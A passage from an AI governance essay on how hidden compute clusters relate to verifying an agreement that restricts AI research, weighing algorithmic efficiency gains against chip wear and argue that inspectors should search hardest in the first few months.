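A hidden group may progress more slowly because it might lack the newest methods, and an agreement that restricted AI research could slow the development of those methods. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting chip production and perhaps the algorithm experiments that use the most compute. But even if efficiency only doubled each year, the number of chips needed would fall from 10,000 to 1,250 in three years.

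Hidden clusters also deteriorate. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would have nearly five interruptions a day, and some would require replacing parts.

Suppose a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips can't get replacements and loses 10% of its chips a year, which is probably faster than it would really lose them. After one year it has 9,000 left. If algorithms are by then six times as efficient, those 9,000 can do the work that 54,000 did before. Wear alone is therefore far too slow to offset algorithmic progress at this rate. The need for parts may help inspectors more, because suppliers could notice orders for specialised equipment that don't match any declared site.

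A hidden cluster also loses relative value as its chips age, because they make up a smaller share of a growing world stock. As with chips sold before a registry opens, this is reassuring only if governments mainly want to stop a rival from getting ahead.

Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could permanently prevent a given capability from spreading. They think verification could give governments time to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before others acquire those capabilities. This gives a custodian a strong reason to search hardest in the first few months, when a hidden cluster still has to be fairly large to be dangerous.
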